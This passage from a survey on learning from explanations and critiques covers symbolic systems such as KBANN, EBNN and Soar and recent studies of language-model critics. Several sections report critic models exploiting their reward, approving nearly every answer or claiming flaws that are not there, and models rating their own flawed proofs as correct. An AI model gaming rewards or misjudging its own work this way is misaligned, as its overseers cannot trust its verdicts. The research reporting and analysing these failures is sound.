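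They also describe ASSERT, a tutoring system that used theory revision in reverse. It started from a correct theory of some concepts in C++ programming and looked for changes that would reproduce a student's wrong answers. The changes showed what the student had probably misunderstood. In a test with 100 students, those who received feedback based on these changes did significantly better afterwards than those who received only basic instruction.

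### Turning the rules into a neural network

EITHER keeps its theory in the form of strict rules. Towell and Shavlik's system, KBANN, converts the rules into a neural network and trains that instead. Each conclusion becomes a unit in the network, and each condition becomes a weighted connection to it. A unit's output is

output = 1 / (1 + e^−(input − bias)),

where the input is the weighted sum of the conditions that hold. Suppose a rule has three conditions, each with a weight of 4, and the unit's bias is 10. If all three hold, the input is 12 and the output is 0.88, which roughly means "true". If only two hold, the input is 8 and the output is 0.12, or roughly "false". At first, then, the network gives the same answers as the rules.

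KBANN also adds connections with weights near zero from features that the rules don't mention, so that training can supply missing conditions. Then it adjusts all the weights and biases to reduce errors on the training examples. If the bias in the example above falls from 10 to 6, any two of the three conditions are enough. EITHER would need three separate rules to express this. Mooney and Ourston think this explains why KBANN did better on promoters, which can bind to a protein at several sites and may need enough of those bonds to form, but not all of them.

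With 80 training examples, KBANN's error rate on promoters was 7.5%. It was consistently at least 5 points more accurate than EITHER. According to Vidal's *Combining Inductive and Analytical Learning*, KBANN made 4 errors on the full set of 106 sequences and an ordinary neural network made 8. The theory was most useful when data was scarce. KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within 5 points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50.

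The content of the rules seems to have mattered, not just the shape of the network. When Towell and Shavlik kept the connections but set their weights at random, KBANN's advantage over an ordinary network disappeared.

But a poor theory could hold learning back. Towell and Shavlik also tested KBANN on splice junctions, the places where a cell cuts unneeded material out of a sequence. The initial theory was sparse and classified 61% of examples correctly. KBANN did much better than an ordinary network when both had few training examples, but about 2 points worse with the largest training set. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the theory may have kept the network from finding a very different and better solution.

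They then damaged the promoter theory on purpose, to find out how bad it could get before it did more harm than good:

| Damage to the theory | Effect |
|---|---|
| Add one irrelevant condition for every two original ones | Still better than an ordinary network |
| Delete up to 10% of the rules | Still better than an ordinary network |
| Reverse 30% of the conditions, so that "A" becomes "not A" | Worse than an ordinary network |
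| Add random rules | Little effect |

The last result is less reassuring than it looks, because the random rules had four conditions on average, so each would apply to only about one sequence in 256. A false rule that an expert finds plausible could apply far more often. Towell and Shavlik concluded that it is better to leave something out of a theory than to include something absolutely false.

### Trusting an explanation according to its accuracy

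KBANN needs people to write the initial theory. Mitchell and Thrun, in *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning for Robot Control*, had a program learn the theory as well. Their method, EBNN, controls a simulated robot that must reach a goal without hitting a wall or an obstacle. The domain theory has one neural network for each action, which predicts the robot's situation after that action.

After each run, EBNN explains the outcome by using these networks to predict it step by step. It then calculates how much the predicted reward would change if the robot's situation at each step had been slightly different. These rates of change, or slopes, provide more information than the reward alone. Many curves can pass through the same three points, but specifying the slopes at those points rules out most of them.

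Slopes from a bad theory would mislead the learner, so EBNN gives them less weight when the theory has predicted badly. For each step it calculates

accuracy = 1 − (prediction error / largest possible prediction error),

and it multiplies these figures together over the steps that follow. If three steps each have an accuracy of 0.9, the explanation's weight is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73. If the accuracy of one step is only 0.2, the weight falls to 0.16, and the program learns mainly from the reward that it observed.

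Mitchell and Thrun compared nine theories, trained on between 5 and 8,192 examples of each action. The more accurate the theory, the faster the robot learned. Even with the worst theories, it did about as well as a robot that learned from rewards alone.

The weighting assumes that a theory that predicts well also has accurate slopes. This assumption can fail, because a network could predict an outcome correctly for the wrong reasons. Mitchell and Thrun call the rule a heuristic and say that how widely it works is an open question. Their simulated world had no randomness or sensor errors, and they averaged only three runs.

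### Does an explanation have to be a proof?

These repairs all let data overrule an explanation. EITHER changes a rule when a proof contradicts a known answer, KBANN adjusts any weight that leads to errors, and EBNN discounts an explanation that predicted badly. But with these repairs, one example is no longer enough to justify a rule. EITHER guarantees only that the revised theory fits the training examples, if those contain no errors. Towell and Shavlik noted that systems that tolerated worse theories generally needed more examples.

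The repairs also worked only on some theories. EITHER and KBANN couldn't use rules with variables such as x and y, so neither could have corrected the stacking theory as Mitchell and colleagues wrote it. Mooney and Shavlik describe FORTE, a successor to EITHER that could revise such rules.

Zito-Wolf blamed the trouble on defining an explanation as a proof. He accepted that this definition made the problem manageable and the programs simpler to build. But a proof needs a complete and correct theory, which he called "untenable" in the many domains where knowledge is partial and events are uncertain. He also argued that the definition excluded much of what people learn from experience, including rules of thumb about what an action will probably do, categories based on observed similarities, and new concepts for describing the world. He wanted to connect explanation with learning from examples,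 and pointed to DeJong and Mooney's schemas as one way to separate explanation from proof.

The results for KBANN and EBNN support him, since both systems learned from theories that could not have supported a correct proof. But a failed proof can help locate the error in a theory. EITHER could find the missing rule about handles because the failed proof showed which condition the two cups did not meet. A trained KBANN network has no such record, and Towell and Shavlik say that people cannot understand what it learns. They developed a way to turn the network back into rules, but on the promoter task these were considerably more complicated than EITHER's.

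## What happens when the critic is wrong?

A model trained on critiques depends on what its critic knows, much as an EBL program depended on its domain theory. But a critic's errors are harder to find in advance, because nobody can read its knowledge the way researchers could read a domain theory. The errors appear only in the critiques, and a language model acting as critic may notice a mistake on one reading and miss it on the next.

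Suppose a model solves 2(x + 3) = 14 by writing 2x + 3 = 14 and gets x = 5.5. It forgot to multiply the 3 by 2, and the right answer is 4. A critic can go wrong here in three ways:

- It can miss a real fault, by calling this solution correct.
- It can invent a fault, by objecting to another solution that correctly gives x = 4.
- It can reach the right verdict for a wrong reason, by rejecting 5.5 on the grounds that the answer has to be a whole number.

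A critic that misses faults resembles an incomplete theory, and one that invents them resembles an incorrect theory. A critic can also be right for a wrong reason, as in EBL, where the false default weight for end tables could still lead to the right answer for a very light box. This error is the hardest to detect, because people usually check a critic by comparing its verdicts with known answers.

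### How often critics err

In *RealCritic* (2025), people reread critiques from CriticBench, an earlier test that counted a critique as good whenever its verdict was right. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but almost a third of the critiques with correct verdicts (26.0% of all critiques) were poor.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in newer models in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They tested the models on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compared two answers to the same request and explained their preferences. The models had to choose the better answer and give reasons. Even when the choice was correct, the critique was unsound 26% of the time for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model built for such comparisons. Gemini chose correctly in 82% of cases, so it was right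 for sound reasons in about 61% of all cases. In one example, a model prefers the better of two answers about the French Revolution because it is well organised, and overlooks the historical mistakes in the other.

These rates depend on what counts as unsound. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the main points of each critique with those of a human critique, so a good point that the person hadn't made could count against the critique. On 49 critiques that Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled, this comparison gave the right result 92% of the time. Without the human critiques, Gemini was right 73% of the time on the same set, and the smaller GPT-5 mini 49%. Checking critiques, like writing them, is therefore hard for models.

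Verdicts are also often wrong when quality is a matter of judgement. Over seven benchmarks of this kind, GPT-5 chose correctly 75% of the time on average and 59% on the worst one. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, had models score draft video captions and the versions that experts had corrected. GPT-5 gave the corrected caption the higher score in 59.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 62.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Stronger models have since replaced these and probably make fewer mistakes.

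### Correcting one's own work

A model can act as the critic of its own answers. Some early experiments on self-correction relied heavily on an outside check to identify which answers needed correcting. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that without such help, language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning. In their work on critique fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues also found that a model did worse when asked to criticise and revise its own answers than when it answered directly. It missed real errors and objected to correct solutions, and its standards varied from one critique to the next.

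OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), a critic model for finding bugs in code, caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did alone.

Interest in self-correction revived with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. However, the ability to write good solutions doesn't automatically bring the ability to judge them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that a model that wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response tended to call it correct, even when a separate verifier (a critic for proofs) easily found flaws. They therefore trained the model with a reward for honest assessment:

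reward = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

A model that writes a worthless proof and correctly identifies its flaws scores 0.24 out of 1, while one that calls the same proof perfect scores 0. A model scores 1 only if its proof is sound and its assessment is accurate.

After this training, the model improved its proofs substantially by repeatedly revising them using its own assessments. With far more computation, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. When it couldn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real gaps in its proof. So a model can now correct itself without outside feedback in at least one demanding field, though it learned to do so partly from experts' grades of proofs and critiques.

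### Rewarding a critic for the repair

A natural way to train a critic is to reward it when its critique leads to a right answer, since this requires no expert to grade the critique. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, examined what a critic learns from this reward. In their set-up, which trains only the critic, another model (the actor) answers a maths question, the critic comments on the answer, and the actor answers again.

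The critics became more helpful, but they were still poor at judging which answers were right. The reward encourages caution. If the actor gets 66 out of 100 questions right at the first attempt, a critic that approves every answer earns 66 points without finding any errors, and each objection to a right answer may lose it a point. The critics that Xi and colleagues trained this way turned fewer right answers into wrong ones but didn't get much better at correcting wrong answers.

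Xi and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, so the critic lost little reward by objecting to a right answer. It corrected more errors, but its critiques also led the actor to abandon right answers. Each reward made the critic better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

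Their remedy has two stages:

1. They reward the critic only for a correct verdict on the first answer, whatever the actor does next.
2. They reward it when the second answer is right, with a further 0.2 for a correct verdict. A penalty keeps it from drifting far from the critic that came out of stage 1.

The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of maths problems, MATH and the easier GSM8K.

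| Critic | MATH: final answers right | MATH: verdicts right | GSM8K: final answers right | GSM8K: verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | 75.7% | – |
| Fine-tuned on sample critiques | 51.8% | 67.6% | 78.8% | 79.4% |
| Rewarded only for repairs (CTRL, an earlier method) | 53.9% | 71.4% | 81.4% | 83.4% |
| Two-stage Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% | 87.7% | 90.4% |

On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice problems, accuracy was 63.4% without a critic. The two-stage critic raised it slightly, to 65.8%, but the critic that had only been fine-tuned lowered it to 59.5%.

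Rewarding correct verdicts at some point seems to matter more than having two separate stages. With a smaller actor and critic on MATH, the full method got 48.6% of answers and 82.8% of verdicts right. Without stage 1, these fell to 47.6% and 79.7%. Keeping stage 1 but dropping the verdict reward and the penalty from stage 2 gave 47.3% and 77.7%. All these critics judged answers better than the CTRL critic, which was right 69.3% of the time. Every version needs training questions with known answers.

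### Rewarding a critic for the verdict

Stage 1 of Critique-RL gives a critic that guesses the right verdict the same reward as one that understands the mistake. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that this flaw matters much more for critics than for models that solve problems. A maths question has so many possible answers that a model rarely reaches the right one through invalid working, and their measurements confirmed this. But a critic choosing between two answers is right half the time by chance, and reinforcement learning then makes it more likely to repeat whatever critique it wrote.

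They used human critiques as an additional training signal. The critic gets nothing for a wrong verdict. For a right one it gets

reward = 1 + λ × bonus,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The bonus is 1 if the critique agrees well enough with a human critique of the same answers, and otherwise 0. To measure agreement, GPT-5 mini extracts the main points of both critiques and combines two fractions, the share of the critic's points that the person also made and the share of the person's points that the critic found. Suppose the person makes two points and the critic makes three. If the critic finds both of the person's points, the combined score (called F1) is 0.8 and it gets the bonus. If it finds only one, the score is 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5.

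Few datasets contain human critiques, so Wang, Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict the bonus for the examples without them. They had to keep updating this model as the critic's writing changed, as Ye and Benton did with their proxies. Giving the bonus on some of the data and rewarding only the verdict on the rest worked worse than giving no bonus.

The bonus had a small effect on verdicts. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter critic chose correctly 61.6% of the time when trained without the bonus and 63.4% when trained with it. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The gap was larger when the critics were used to choose the best of eight programs written by another model. The verdict-only critic's choices passed the tests 75.0% of the time, slightly below that model's ordinary score of 77.1%, while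 the choices of the critic trained with the bonus passed 86.0% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues also used each critic to train a model. When the two resulting models were compared, the one trained with the bonus critic won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, averaged over four judges.

The verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 had a similar problem. Experts had scored proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier's reward depended on how closely its scores matched theirs, so it could earn full reward on a flawed proof while describing flaws that weren't there. Shao and colleagues had experts grade some of its critiques, trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws existed, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's grade. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. However, the second model both helped determine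 the reward and produced the 0.96 figure, so over-optimization could account for part of the rise.

*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) describes a way to check critiques without an expert. The model revises an answer several times using the same critique, and the critique's reward depends on how many of the revisions are correct. If six out of eight are correct, for example, the critique might get a reward of 0.75. A critique that reaches the right verdict by luck but gives bad reasons should lead to fewer correct revisions. More revisions make the reward more reliable but take more computation.

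### How much error can training tolerate?

Training can tolerate some wrong critiques, since critique fine-tuning worked even though about a fifth of the critiques that Wang and colleagues inspected contained mistakes. But this result doesn't show how much better accurate critiques would have worked.

Cen and colleagues tested deliberately flawed critiques. Normally, an expert criticises a model's draft caption for a video, the model revises it, and a reviewer checks the result. They trained the open model Qwen3-VL-8B on the drafts, critiques and corrected captions, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage the critiques in different ways and repeated the training. For example, given a critique that a man is wearing black, not white, Gemini wrote a false version in which he is wearing blue, and a version without a correction, which noted only that he isn't wearing white.

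| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Prefers the corrected caption |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' critiques after review | 18.2 | 89.8% |
| Experts' critiques before review | 14.8 | 73.1% |
| Correction removed | 13.4 | 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's own critiques | 12.7 | 62.0% |
| A necessary point removed | 12.5 | 56.6% |
| A false point put in | 12.1 | 47.1% |
| None (corrected captions only) | 12.0 | 50.9% |

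The caption score measures how many short sequences of words a caption shares with the expert version, so even good captions score low. Putting a false point into the critiques removed almost all of their benefit for captioning and left the model slightly worse than chance at recognising the better caption. Leaving out a necessary point did a little less damage, in line with Towell and Shavlik's conclusion that a gap in a theory is better than a falsehood. The experts' own mistakes were harmful too, since over half of the captioning gain disappeared without the review.

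Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, ran the shuffled-critique test that the earlier work on language models lacked. They train a model to produce a corrected answer from a maths problem, its own first attempt and a critique. In use, the model sees only the problem. For about 10,000 problems they kept everything else the same and changed only the critiques:

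| Critiques used in training | MATH-500 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| Written about the model's own attempt | 55.5% | 31.7% |
| The same generic sentence every time | 54.0% | 26.7% |
| Written about unrelated problems | 53.3% | 18.3% |

Irrelevant critiques were worse than empty ones. The 13-point gap on AMC23 amounts to only about five problems, because that test has 40. The gap on MATH-500 is small but larger than the variation between runs. Every version trained the model to produce the same corrected answers, which may have limited the harm. A false critique that led to a false correction could do more harm.

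Kapusuzoglu and colleagues present another experiment as evidence that training is robust to the quality of critiques. Training worked best when half of the model's first attempts were right and half were wrong. But the experiment varied the correctness of the attempts, not the critiques, so it doesn't show how many wrong critiques a model can tolerate.

To measure how false critiques affect training, researchers would need to make, say, 10%, 20% and 50% of the critiques false and train a model on each mixture. The closest evidence concerns wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), accuracy fell by 1.5% when a tenth of the answers were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were, with no sign of a level below which errors were harmless. Wrong critiques could do less harm than wrong answers, since a partly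 wrong critique may still contain useful advice, or more harm, since a false explanation can mislead a model about many other problems.

The pattern of a critic's errors probably matters as much as their number. Occasional errors in different directions may partly cancel out over thousands of critiques. A false belief that the critic holds consistently is more like a false premise in a domain theory, and more critiques from the same critic won't correct it.

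### Checking the critic

The available checks catch different errors and require different things:

| Check | What it needs | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the verdict with a known answer | Problems with known answers | A right verdict for a wrong reason |
| Revise the answer and test the result | A test, and computation for the revisions | A false point that the reviser ignores or works around |
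| Compare the critique with a human one | Experts' time | Mistakes the expert also makes |
| Have a second model check the reported faults | Some expert gradings to train it | Mistakes both models make |
| Derive the critique by formal logic | A formal description, and test cases with known outcomes | A mistake that no test case exposes |

Formal logic goes furthest in removing the critic's own judgement. Vasileiou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Verified Action Theories from Informal Specifications via Explanation-Guided Refinement*, used it to repair domain theories for planners, starting from descriptions that they knew to be wrong. They took plain-language descriptions of six planning domains, including Blocksworld, and randomly removed, added or reversed 40%, 60% or 80% of the conditions and effects of the actions. The repair then works as follows:

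1. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, turns the faulty description into a formal theory of what each action requires and does.
2. A logic solver tries the theory on 20 tasks, of which ten have a solution and ten are impossible.
3. If the theory gives the wrong result on a task, the solver finds a minimal set of rules that together produce it.
4. The language model receives these rules in plain words, with the information that at least one of them is wrong, and revises the theory. The process repeats up to ten times.

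For instance, one task is to put block A on block B when both are on the table. In the theory, picking up a block takes it off the table, but stacking a block wrongly requires it to be on the table. The solver finds no plan and traces the failure to these two rules. The language model can then delete the second rule. EITHER also used failed proofs to find errors in a theory, but here a language model proposes the change.

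The method produced a theory that passed all 20 tasks in 15 of the 18 combinations of domain and damage. When the language model was told only which task had failed, without the explanation, it produced such a theory in 3 combinations, and in 12 it ended with a theory that couldn't solve any of the solvable tasks. A theory like that can still pass the impossible tasks by permitting almost nothing, much as the cautious critics in Critique-RL earned rewards by approving almost everything. This is some of the clearest evidence that an explanation can help much more than a verdict, although the explanations here come from a solver and the language model's weights don't change.

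Some of the success probably came from what GPT-5.2 already knew about blocks and lifts. The three failures were all in Mystery, which has the same structure as Blocksworld but uses unhelpful names such as "harmony" and "feast". The best Mystery theory passed 16 of the 20 tasks. With less damaged descriptions, the Mystery theories solved every solvable task but also allowed plans for several impossible ones.

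Vasileiou and colleagues also needed to know in advance which tasks were possible. Their method can therefore work when the description of the domain is wrong, but not when an answer in the test set is wrong. A false rule that affects none of the 20 tasks would also remain in the theory.

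## Do lessons spread too far, or not far enough?

A lesson can be right about the case it came from and still be overgeneral, applying where it shouldn't, or over-specific, failing to apply where it should. Either error can occur even when the domain theory and the critic are correct. In EBL, both could come from an explanation in which every step was correct.

### What Soar's explanations left out

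The conditions of a Soar chunk are the facts that Soar's rules matched while solving a subproblem. Those conditions are enough if the result depended on nothing else. But a result can also depend on something being absent, and then there is no matched fact to include in the conditions.

Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell analysed this problem in 1986. *Varieties of Learning in Soar* (Steier, Laird and colleagues, 1987) illustrates it with the task of finding the highest number in a set. Soar compares each number in turn with the highest so far. When no numbers are left, none of its rules apply, and it recognises from this impasse that it has finished.

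Suppose Soar has to find the highest number in a set containing 4, 9 and 6. It correctly returns 9 and learns a chunk, which is roughly the rule that if a set contains x, y and z, and x is larger than y and z, then x is the highest number. The chunk lacks the condition that the set contains nothing else. If Soar is later given a set of 4, 9, 6 and 12, the chunk can match with x as 9 and give the wrong answer.

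A person can supply the missing condition immediately, but Soar would have to work out why none of its other rules applied. Steier and colleagues thought this might be possible in principle but would take far too much computation, and the resulting chunk could be slower to use than the original problem solving. Soar therefore left such conditions out, and its developers looked for ways to recover from the errors this caused.

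Current versions of Soar can still learn overgeneral chunks. The manual's chapter *Procedural Knowledge Learning* lists tests for absence and running out of options among the causes. Users can set Soar to reject any chunk whose explanation relied on an absence within the subproblem. By default Soar accepts these chunks, because many such tests are harmless and some programs use them so often that Soar would otherwise learn nothing.

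The manual also describes a case where programmers deliberately leave out a condition. An agent that learns from instructions should end up with a chunk that works without the instruction, so that it doesn't need the same instruction every time. Programmers can do this by having the agent recall the instruction from long-term memory during the subproblem, which keeps the instruction out of the chunk's conditions. But the instruction may have been what limited the action to the right situations, so the chunk easily becomes overgeneral. To prevent this, the programmer has to make the agent's rules check the situation itself for the corresponding features.

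Training on critiques carries a similar risk. Song and colleagues train a model to give its corrected answer without the critique in the prompt. If the critique alone made clear when the correction was appropriate, the model has to infer this from the problem.

### Why correct rules came out too narrow

Etzioni and Minton found that EBL in PRODIGY could learn rules that were too specific. There are usually several ways to prove that an example falls under a concept, and each proof leads to a different rule. EBL finds the most general rule that one particular proof supports, but another proof might support a much more general one.

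In the stacking example's domain theory, x can safely go on y if y is not fragile or if x is lighter than y. Suppose the program is also told that the end table is not fragile. If it uses that fact in its proof, it learns that anything can go on an object that isn't fragile. If it uses the weights instead, it learns only that things weighing less than 5 can go on end tables. Both rules are correct given the theory, but the second depends unnecessarily on a volume, a density and a type of furniture.

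According to *DYNAMIC*, a paper on a learning module for PRODIGY, most EBL systems translated the record of their search on a training problem directly into a proof. This made proofs easy to obtain but could tie the rules to incidental features of the problem. The module used training problems only to identify what was worth learning, not to determine the explanation.

How people described a task to the program could also make its rules too narrow. Laird and colleagues discuss an earlier program for the Eight Puzzle that stored the board as a list, with the position of the gap first, then that of tile 1, and so on. With this list, Soar couldn't have looked up a position without also specifying a tile, so its chunks would have tested which tile it was even when only the position mattered. Laird and colleagues avoided this by representing tiles and positions as separate objects.

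The largest measured effect comes from a change to Soar's learning procedure. According to the Soar manual, the same arithmetic program learned 1,263 rules under version 9.4 and 8 under version 9.6. One of these rules concerns a column where the program has to subtract 7 from 0 and the next two digits to the left are 0 and then 5, as in 500 − 7. In version 9.4, the rule applied only to those exact digits. In version 9.6, it applies whenever the upper digit is smaller than the lower one, the next digit to the left is 0, and the digit beyond that is at least 1. There are 45 such pairs of upper and lower digits and 9 possible values for the leftmost digit, so the new rule covers 45 × 9 = 405 combinations.

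The old version recorded only the particular values that its rules had matched. The new one also records which parts of the original rules were variables and the limits on them. It can therefore compute how far each value could have varied, much as EBL's backward pass does.

Sometimes Soar cannot learn a chunk with the right generality, so the chunk must be either too narrow or too general. Suppose one rule adds two numbers and another checks that the total is less than 5. Soar's rule language cannot express this calculation in a chunk's conditions, so if the numbers were 1 and 3, Soar learns a correct but very narrow chunk that applies only to 1 and 3. When Laird and colleagues designed chunking, they also preferred narrow chunks in doubtful cases, because Soar could make up for them by learning more. An overgeneral chunk can give a wrong answer and prevent the impasse that would have led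 to further reasoning.

### Feedback that spreads to other requests

Unlike Soar's rules, an English sentence can express almost any limit on when a lesson applies, but the model has to follow it. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in *RLVF* with 100 pieces of feedback, each meant to apply only in some situations, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". GPT-4 wrote half of them. The model was Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is small and old by current standards.

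When they simply put the feedback in the prompt, with an instruction to use it only where relevant, the model often followed it elsewhere too. Their alternative, C3PO, turns one sentence of feedback into training data:

1. GPT-4 lists categories of request for which the feedback might be relevant.
2. In each category, it writes some requests to which the feedback applies and some near misses, which look related but to which it doesn't apply. For feedback about answering Python coding questions with code alone, one near miss asks whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.
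3. The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing dataset, such as a question about the Haitian revolution.
4. The model answers all the requests. Where the feedback applies, it also revises its answer to follow the feedback.
5. Fine-tuning teaches the model to prefer the revised answers where the feedback applies, and to keep giving its original answers everywhere else.

The quantity that training minimises has a term for each kind of request:

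loss = L_prefer(relevant) + λ₁ × L_imitate(unrelated) + λ₂ × L_imitate(near misses)

The first term is small when the model favours its revised answers over the originals. The other two are small when it would still give its original answers. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training protects the old behaviour.

Stephan and colleagues scored each method by comparing its answers with the original model's, mostly using GPT-4 as the judge. A score of 1 in the first column below would mean the new answers always followed the feedback much better. The second column measures how much the model's behaviour changed, in either direction, where the feedback didn't apply.

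| Method | Improvement where the feedback applies | Change where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether the feedback applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Imitate revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Imitate revised answers, and original answers elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Prefer revised answers, with nothing to protect other behaviour | 0.33 | 0.52 |
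| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

C3PO reduced unwanted changes by about 70% compared with prompting, although the paper's abstract gives 30%. But it followed the feedback about 17% less in cases where the feedback applied.

The model in the fifth row was trained without counterexamples, only on requests to which the feedback applied, and its behaviour on other requests changed as much as it did with prompting. Better wording of the feedback wouldn't have helped, since the model was learning from answers and none of them showed where the feedback stopped applying. C3PO therefore learns the scope of a lesson from examples of where it applies and where it doesn't, which is closer to similarity-based learning than to EBL.

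However, GPT-4 determines where that boundary lies. If it wrongly applied the emoji rule to calendar invitations, C3PO would train the model to make the same mistake. The test might not reveal this, because the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests and GPT-4 did most of the scoring. C3PO also needed a lot of data for one sentence of feedback, including 960 near misses and 960 unrelated requests.

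In one version, Stephan and colleagues trained the model to reproduce the original model's probabilities for every possible next token on requests outside the feedback's scope, instead of just imitating its answers. This protected old behaviour too strictly, and the model followed the feedback much less where it should have. Combining lessons worked better. The researchers trained separate sets of weight changes for two pieces of feedback and added them together. Over ten such pairs, the model followed both about as well as it had followed each alone.

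Newer models are probably better at judging when an instruction applies, but they still make mistakes. The agents that Han and colleagues tested in 2026 sometimes copied a skill's templates even when the templates conflicted with the task.

### Critiques that models fail to use

An over-specific lesson works on its original case but not on enough others. A more basic problem is that models sometimes can't correct even the original case when given a good critique. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Feedback Friction* by giving models unusually good feedback and up to ten chances to use it.

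Jiang and colleagues tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, on nine sets of questions. When a model answered a question wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini received the right answer, the full solution where one existed, and all previous attempts. It then explained which step was wrong and how to fix it. It was supposed to do this without revealing the answer, and a filter masked the answer if it appeared anyway. The tested model then tried again with the whole history in its prompt.

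With the feedback, Llama 4 Maverick had solved 73.3% of the AIME 2024 competition problems after ten rounds, compared with 46.6% when it was told only that its answers were wrong. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it reached 96.5% instead of 85.9%. But most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and even the best models ended below the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues estimated they would have reached by using all the feedback successfully. The gap was 15% to 25% on AIME and 3% to 8% on GPQA.

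Another model, o4-mini, then sorted Claude's remaining errors by cause. In the four question sets for which Jiang and colleagues report this breakdown, it classified 62.8% to 100% of the errors as failures to use clear and accurate feedback, and attributed most of the rest to faults in the feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its classifications in a sample.

These percentages make the problem look larger than it is. They cover only questions that a model still got wrong after ten rounds, so they exclude every case where the feedback worked. AIME 2024 also has just 30 problems, so its figure of 100% is based on a small number of failures.

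Jiang and colleagues call the failure "feedback resistance", but a model may fail because it lacks the ability to follow the feedback. In one task, models had to multiply five-digit numbers using the rules of base 16, and none got more than 20% right after ten rounds. The Claude models had little trouble with the ordinary version. A student who knows that the third line of a calculation is wrong can also get it wrong again without resisting the correction.

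They tested several possible explanations and found little support for any of them:

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model is too confident in its first answer | Compare the probabilities of its tokens with its later success at multiplication | No significant relationship |
| It clings to beliefs about familiar subjects | Compare its success with how often people view the relevant Wikipedia pages | No consistent pattern |
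| The problem needs too many steps | Compare its success with the expected number of reasoning steps | Very little relationship |
| Some questions are hard for every model | Check whether different models fail on the same questions | Little overlap |

Repetition was part of the problem. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two options after learning that they were wrong, even though trying each option in turn would have found the right one. Making the models' answers more random in later rounds barely helped. Jiang and colleagues got better results by also sampling 25 answers at a time and choosing among those the model had not already tried, but accuracy remained below the estimated ceiling on every set of questions they tested.

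The difficulty limits any method that trains on refinements, because a model can't learn from corrections it fails to make. Even with step-by-step critiques, the model that Zhang and colleagues tested was unable to correct its answers to nearly half of the problems it had repeatedly failed. Those were presumably among the problems on which it most needed to improve.

More recent results suggest that larger models make better use of feedback but still miss some of it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared attempts to improve faulty answers with and without feedback. On 1,000 naturalistic cases, feedback raised the share of faults fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The small model gained more percentage points, but it had more faults left to fix. Assuming each model would still have fixed the faults it could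 fix without feedback, feedback let the large model fix 63% of the rest and the small one 36%. On 2,000 cases with artificially introduced faults, the large model fixed 95.6% with feedback and the small one 77.9%.

### Choosing lessons that carry over

A critique that corrects one answer may be useless for the next question. *FLEx*, by Avsian, Richardson and colleagues (2026), tries to find a few explanations of errors that will help with many questions, and combines them into a short text for the prompt. It works as follows:

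1. The model answers a set of training questions, and the researchers collect its errors.
2. They group errors that produce similar activity inside the model, and pick the most typical error from each group.
3. A person explains each of these errors. The explanation passes if the model gets the question right when it sees the explanation after its wrong answer. Otherwise the person rewrites it or moves on to another error in the group.
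4. GPT-4o mini writes 50 different summaries of all the explanations together.
5. The researchers choose one summary and put it in front of every new question.

Step 3 tests an explanation only on its own question, as RIMRULE does with its rules. The attempt to make lessons general lies in choosing typical errors and in the choice of summary. For the latter, Avsian and colleagues measure how an explanation changes the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, and how each summary changes it. They prefer summaries whose effect is similar to that of the explanations:

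score = Σ wᵢ × similarity(change from explanation i, change from the summary)

The weight wᵢ is the share of errors in explanation i's group. Suppose three groups contain 60%, 30% and 10% of the errors. A summary with similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 scores 0.54 + 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.70. Another with similarities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 scores 0.30 + 0.27 + 0.09 = 0.66. The method picks the first summary because it better covers the most common kind of error, though it barely covers the rarest.

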